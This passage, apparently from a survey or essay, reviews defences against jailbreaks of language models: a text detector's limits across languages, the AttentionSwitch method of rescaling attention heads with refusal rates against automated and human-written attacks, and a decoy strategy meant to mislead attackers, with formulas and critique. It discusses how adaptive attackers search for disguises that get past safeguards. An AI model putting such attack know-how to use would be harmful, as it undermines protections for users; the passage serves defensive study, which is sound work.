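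Language raises the same problem. T3 learned from English text and detected harmful text about equally well in more than 14 languages. If the harmless examples in that test were also in English, the detector might have treated any other language as unusual. It would then block a harmless question in Welsh along with the Welsh fable.

Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which both kinds of text came from the same source, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. The researchers blame the data, since many of the supposedly safe answers contained profanity and differed little from the rejected ones. That explanation is fair, but it means an operator has to define safe use carefully before the method can work. The researchers suggest using T3 for clearly unusual text and a model that can reason about intent for the rest.

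### Adjusting the guarded model itself

A defender can also strengthen the guarded model's own tendency to refuse. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, do this by adjusting some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. AttentionSwitch isn't a separate classifier. It leaves the model's original weights alone and multiplies the output of about 20% of the heads by a factor

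α = exp(λ tanh(u))

where u depends on what the head is currently looking for in the text. With the chosen λ = ln 5, the factor lies between 1/5 and 5, so it can weaken a head or strengthen it. Training selects the heads and learns how to calculate u at the same time. It rewards refusals of harmful requests and, for harmless ones, the answers that the model would have given anyway.

Training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples took about a minute on average. The researchers tested five open models on 2,115 harmful requests, spread evenly over plain requests and eight kinds of attack. The models rejected 96.58% of these requests when the training examples included two of the eight kinds of attack, and 96.44% when all 15 harmful examples were plain requests.

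The models had rejected 71% before any adjustment, so the plain examples removed about seven eighths of the remaining failures. The rejection rate for jailbreaks written by people rose from 57% to 94%, although training had included none of them. One plausible explanation is that the models often detected the intent behind a disguise but responded to it too weakly, and the adjustment strengthened that response. If so, a disguise that hides the intent completely would still succeed.

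Attack examples did help, however. Training on 15 attack examples written by people, with no plain ones, brought the rejection rate to 98.32%, leaving half as many failures as plain training did. Six of the eight attacks search automatically for strings of tokens that make the model comply, so success against one is probably good evidence of success against the others. None of the eight was designed to test combinations of skills.

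The results are weaker against attackers who adapt. Obidov and colleagues ran two automated attacks directly against the adjusted models, which had been trained only on plain requests. The models rejected 85% on average, compared with 59% without the adjustment. In the worst case, they rejected 71%.

The training did little harm to honest users in the tests. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 8.6% to 10.3% after plain training, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But the tests didn't include disguised harmless requests, and Gupta and colleagues found that models refused these much more often after being retrained on disguised harmful ones. Training on plain requests may avoid this, which would be easy to check.

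An operator also needs access to the guarded model's internals and must retest the model after each adjustment. Sangfor chose a separate classifier partly to avoid this retesting.

### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues propose changing what the attacker believes instead of what the defender can detect. In their basic game, the attacker finds the least protected of N skill combinations, which forces the defender to spread a limited budget over all of them. If the defender could convince the attacker that one combination is the weakest, the defender could protect that one and wait for the attacker to use it.

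Without transfer, fully protecting one combination for one intent takes one unit of effort. A deceived attacker uses only the decoy, so the accuracy on the other N − 1 combinations no longer affects the outcome. The defender should buy one decoy for each intent, starting with the most likely. For a whole-number budget c that is no larger than the number of intents, the share of attacks that succeed is

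J = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_c)

where p₁ is the probability of the most likely intent, p₂ that of the next, and so on. N has dropped out of the formula. With 120 triples, 50 equally likely intents and a budget of 10, the success rate falls from 99.8% to 80%. With a single intent, one unit of effort is enough to stop every attack.

Wu and colleagues prove that this result is never worse for the defender than the basic game, and they call the defence optimal. Their proof shows the best way to divide the budget once the attacker believes the false signal, but not that a defender can produce such a signal.

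The model can be extended to cases where not all attackers believe the signal. With one intent, 120 triples and a budget of 10, the defender puts one unit on the decoy and spreads the other nine over the remaining 119 triples, which gives 7.6% accuracy on each. If a share q of attackers believe the signal, the attackers' success rate is (1 − q) × 92.4%. That is 9% when nine in ten believe it and 46% when half do. If nobody does, it is 92.4%, only slightly above the 91.7% without a decoy. The decoy uses little of the budget, so the success rate depends almost entirely on q.

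It looks difficult to make attackers believe in the decoy. Wu and colleagues suggest accepting a harmful request in the decoy's disguise and returning a harmless, uninformative answer that could pass for an ordinary mistake by the model. But the defence really is weak against the other 119 triples. Wu and colleagues' own automated attack tries each combination five times before choosing. If tries are independent, about 80 of the 119 would get past the defence all five times, and the decoy could at best tie with them. An attacker choosing at random among the apparent winners would pick the decoy about one time in 81. The deception makes more sense against an attacker who stops searching at the first disguise that seems to work.

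The experiment with real models doesn't test belief either. Wu and colleagues made their automated attacker use the disguises that the models had resisted best. The share of attacks that got past the filter and produced a useful answer fell by 40% to 71% on the four main models, and by similar amounts on GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. This estimates what a perfect deception would achieve with the models' existing protection. The models were far from fully protected even against these disguises, since about 31% of attacks on GPT-4 would still have succeeded, down from 52%.

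A proper test would give attackers the fake answers and let them choose what to do next. The outcome would probably depend on how easily they can check an answer. A programmer can run code and see that it fails. Sharma and colleagues point out that people without scientific training usually can't verify technical instructions, so a false answer might mislead them for longer. But it would mislead honest users too. A chemistry student whose question was wrongly flagged would get a useless answer with no sign that anything had been blocked. After an ordinary refusal, the student would at least know to look elsewhere.
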